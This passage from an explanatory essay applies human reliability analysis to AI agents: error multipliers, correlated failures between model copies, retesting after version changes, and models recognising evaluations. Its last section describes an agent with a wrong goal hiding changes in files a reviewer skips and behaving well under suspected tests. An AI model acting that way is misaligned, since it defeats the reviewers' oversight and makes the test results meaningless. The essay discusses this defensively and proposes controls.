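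This approach finds failures but doesn't give a fair estimate of how often they happen, because it returns to tasks that have failed. A team should keep a separate random sample for estimating error rates. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn that a task with few tests may be unexamined rather than safe.

The release task's publishing command would get a score of 5. A team could rehearse it many times in a copy of the registry without repeating the 58 steps before it. Some rehearsals should include deliberate faults, such as a password file in the package, to test whether the agent and the reviewer notice them. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang and colleagues also removed failed actions from some records, to measure the effect of removing errors as well as adding them.

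### Context length, unclear instructions and unreliable tools

THERP adjusts error probabilities for conditions such as stress. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) matches twelve common causes of human error to causes in AI agents. It compares fatigue to a task that needs more context than the agent can process, distraction to inputs that make the agent neglect its policies, and a lack of resources to a missing tool. These analogies aren't measurements, but they suggest what to test.

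| Condition | How to test it | Invented effect on the release task |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | Give the agent the same step early and late in a record | Doubles the error rate in the last 20 working steps |
| Unclear instructions | Reword the request or remove details | Doubles the error rate in planning |
| Unreliable tools | Make some calls time out or return wrong values | Raises the error rate in all working steps by half |

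Together, these three conditions would raise the share of runs that reach the release with an error from 28.6% to about 50%.

A test of whole tasks can also give these multipliers. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks with the original instructions and 68% with reworded ones. If the number of steps stays the same and any error is fatal, the error rate per step rises by a factor of

ln(0.68)/ln(0.80) ≈ 1.7

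In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 15 models. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the tools' data, and made tools fail with 20% probability. Most models performed well despite the faults and format changes, but rewording the instructions affected many of them more. This is a good reason for a team with limited time to test rewordings of its own instructions first.

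They measure reliability by consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and how much harm those failures do. Across two years of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. This may not hold for all kinds of work. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tests agents on finding the causes of software faults, moving to a stronger model mainly improved consistency. The share of cases solved on some attempts but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by 2 to 7 percentage points.

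Multiplying the effects assumes that the conditions don't interact. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) criticizes human reliability analysis for the same assumption, because workload and time pressure change and affect each other during an event. Similarly, an agent may handle a failed tool call worse when its context is long. The team should test the combinations of conditions it expects to be most common.

### Is "reliability" well defined for an agent?

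Rabanser and colleagues explain that classical reliability needs a clear definition of failure, a known range of tasks and fixed operating conditions. A general-purpose agent has none of these, because it may encounter any website, tool or request.

Restricting the analysis to one kind of task solves much of this problem. In the release example, the team knows which tools the agent uses and can define a failure as a faulty package, a leaked secret or an email to the wrong people. The resulting numbers don't apply if the same agent starts answering customers' questions.

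Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) point out in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* that existing methods have no task types or context factors designed for people who work with AI. Analysts could fit AI into existing factors, such as software quality or training, but the values for those factors come from other systems. Skogstad and colleagues prefer adding new task types and factors if analysts keep using these methods. They also warn that analysts can easily be too optimistic about people who rarely have to act but must take over when something goes wrong. If the agent improves, the team should therefore measure its reviewers again instead of assuming that they still miss only 10% of faulty runs.

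### Copies of a model repeat the same errors

Two copies of a model are nearly identical, unlike two plant operators, who have different memories and habits. In *LEAF* (2026), a test of models that control robots, researchers gave a failed task to a fresh copy of the agent twice under the same conditions. Both attempts had the same outcome in 90% of pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for Sonnet 5.5. Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

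In human reliability analysis, an analyst can handle this by assuming high or complete dependence between copies until tests show otherwise. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates two measures. The first, how often both models are wrong when at least one is, matters most when one model checks another. The second, how often they give the same answer when both are wrong, matters most in a vote.

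### Model versions change quickly

An agent's measured error rates can become obsolete as soon as the model version, the harness or a tool changes.

The list of steps, the possible harms and the position of the release gate usually stay the same after an update, so the team mainly has to measure the error rates again. This is much easier with an agent than with people, because a harness can run hundreds of tests in parallel. But small changes are still hard to detect. Suppose an update raises the share of runs that reach the release with an error from 28.6% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, the team would need about 270 independent runs of each version. So it should keep the gate in place after an update, even if the first few dozen tests look good.

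### Models may recognize a test

An agent could also behave better in tests than in real work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones internally. Evidence that this changes their behavior is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), some researchers changed models' safety-related behavior by making them more or less aware of being tested, but the effects varied in size and direction. Others added or removed statements in which reasoning models recognized a test, and found little effect on the models' answers.

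Plant operators also know when they are in a simulator, so this problem isn't unique to AI, but it can prevent an assessment entirely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

The best available response is to measure errors in real work too. The team could closely review a random sample of actual releases and compare the error rate with its test results. If the rate in 100 ordinary releases is much higher than in the tests, the tests are missing something, whether or not the model recognized them as tests. This works poorly for rare and very harmful actions, since a sample of 100 may contain none.

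### A wrong goal is not a random slip

The analysis assumes that the reviewer doesn't affect which errors the agent makes. But an agent pursuing a wrong goal might choose actions the reviewer is likely to miss. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Bellay and colleagues distinguish unintentional errors from deliberate violations such as sabotage.

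Suppose a reviewer reads 90% of the changed files and always recognizes an error in them. If errors fall at random, the reviewer misses 10% of them. But an agent that wanted to hide a change, and could predict which files the reviewer would skip, could put it in one of those files every time. The reviewer would miss every such change, and the 2.9% figure for faulty releases would no longer be valid. Testing the agent 300 times wouldn't reveal the problem if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

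Human reliability analysis has no good way to put a probability on this. The team can instead limit what the agent can do, whatever its goal. It can keep the publishing password out of the agent's reach, have a separate program build the package from the files that the reviewer approved, and pick some files at random for close reading. These controls also prevent ordinary mistakes, but they come from security engineering, where designers usually assume that someone is trying to get past them.
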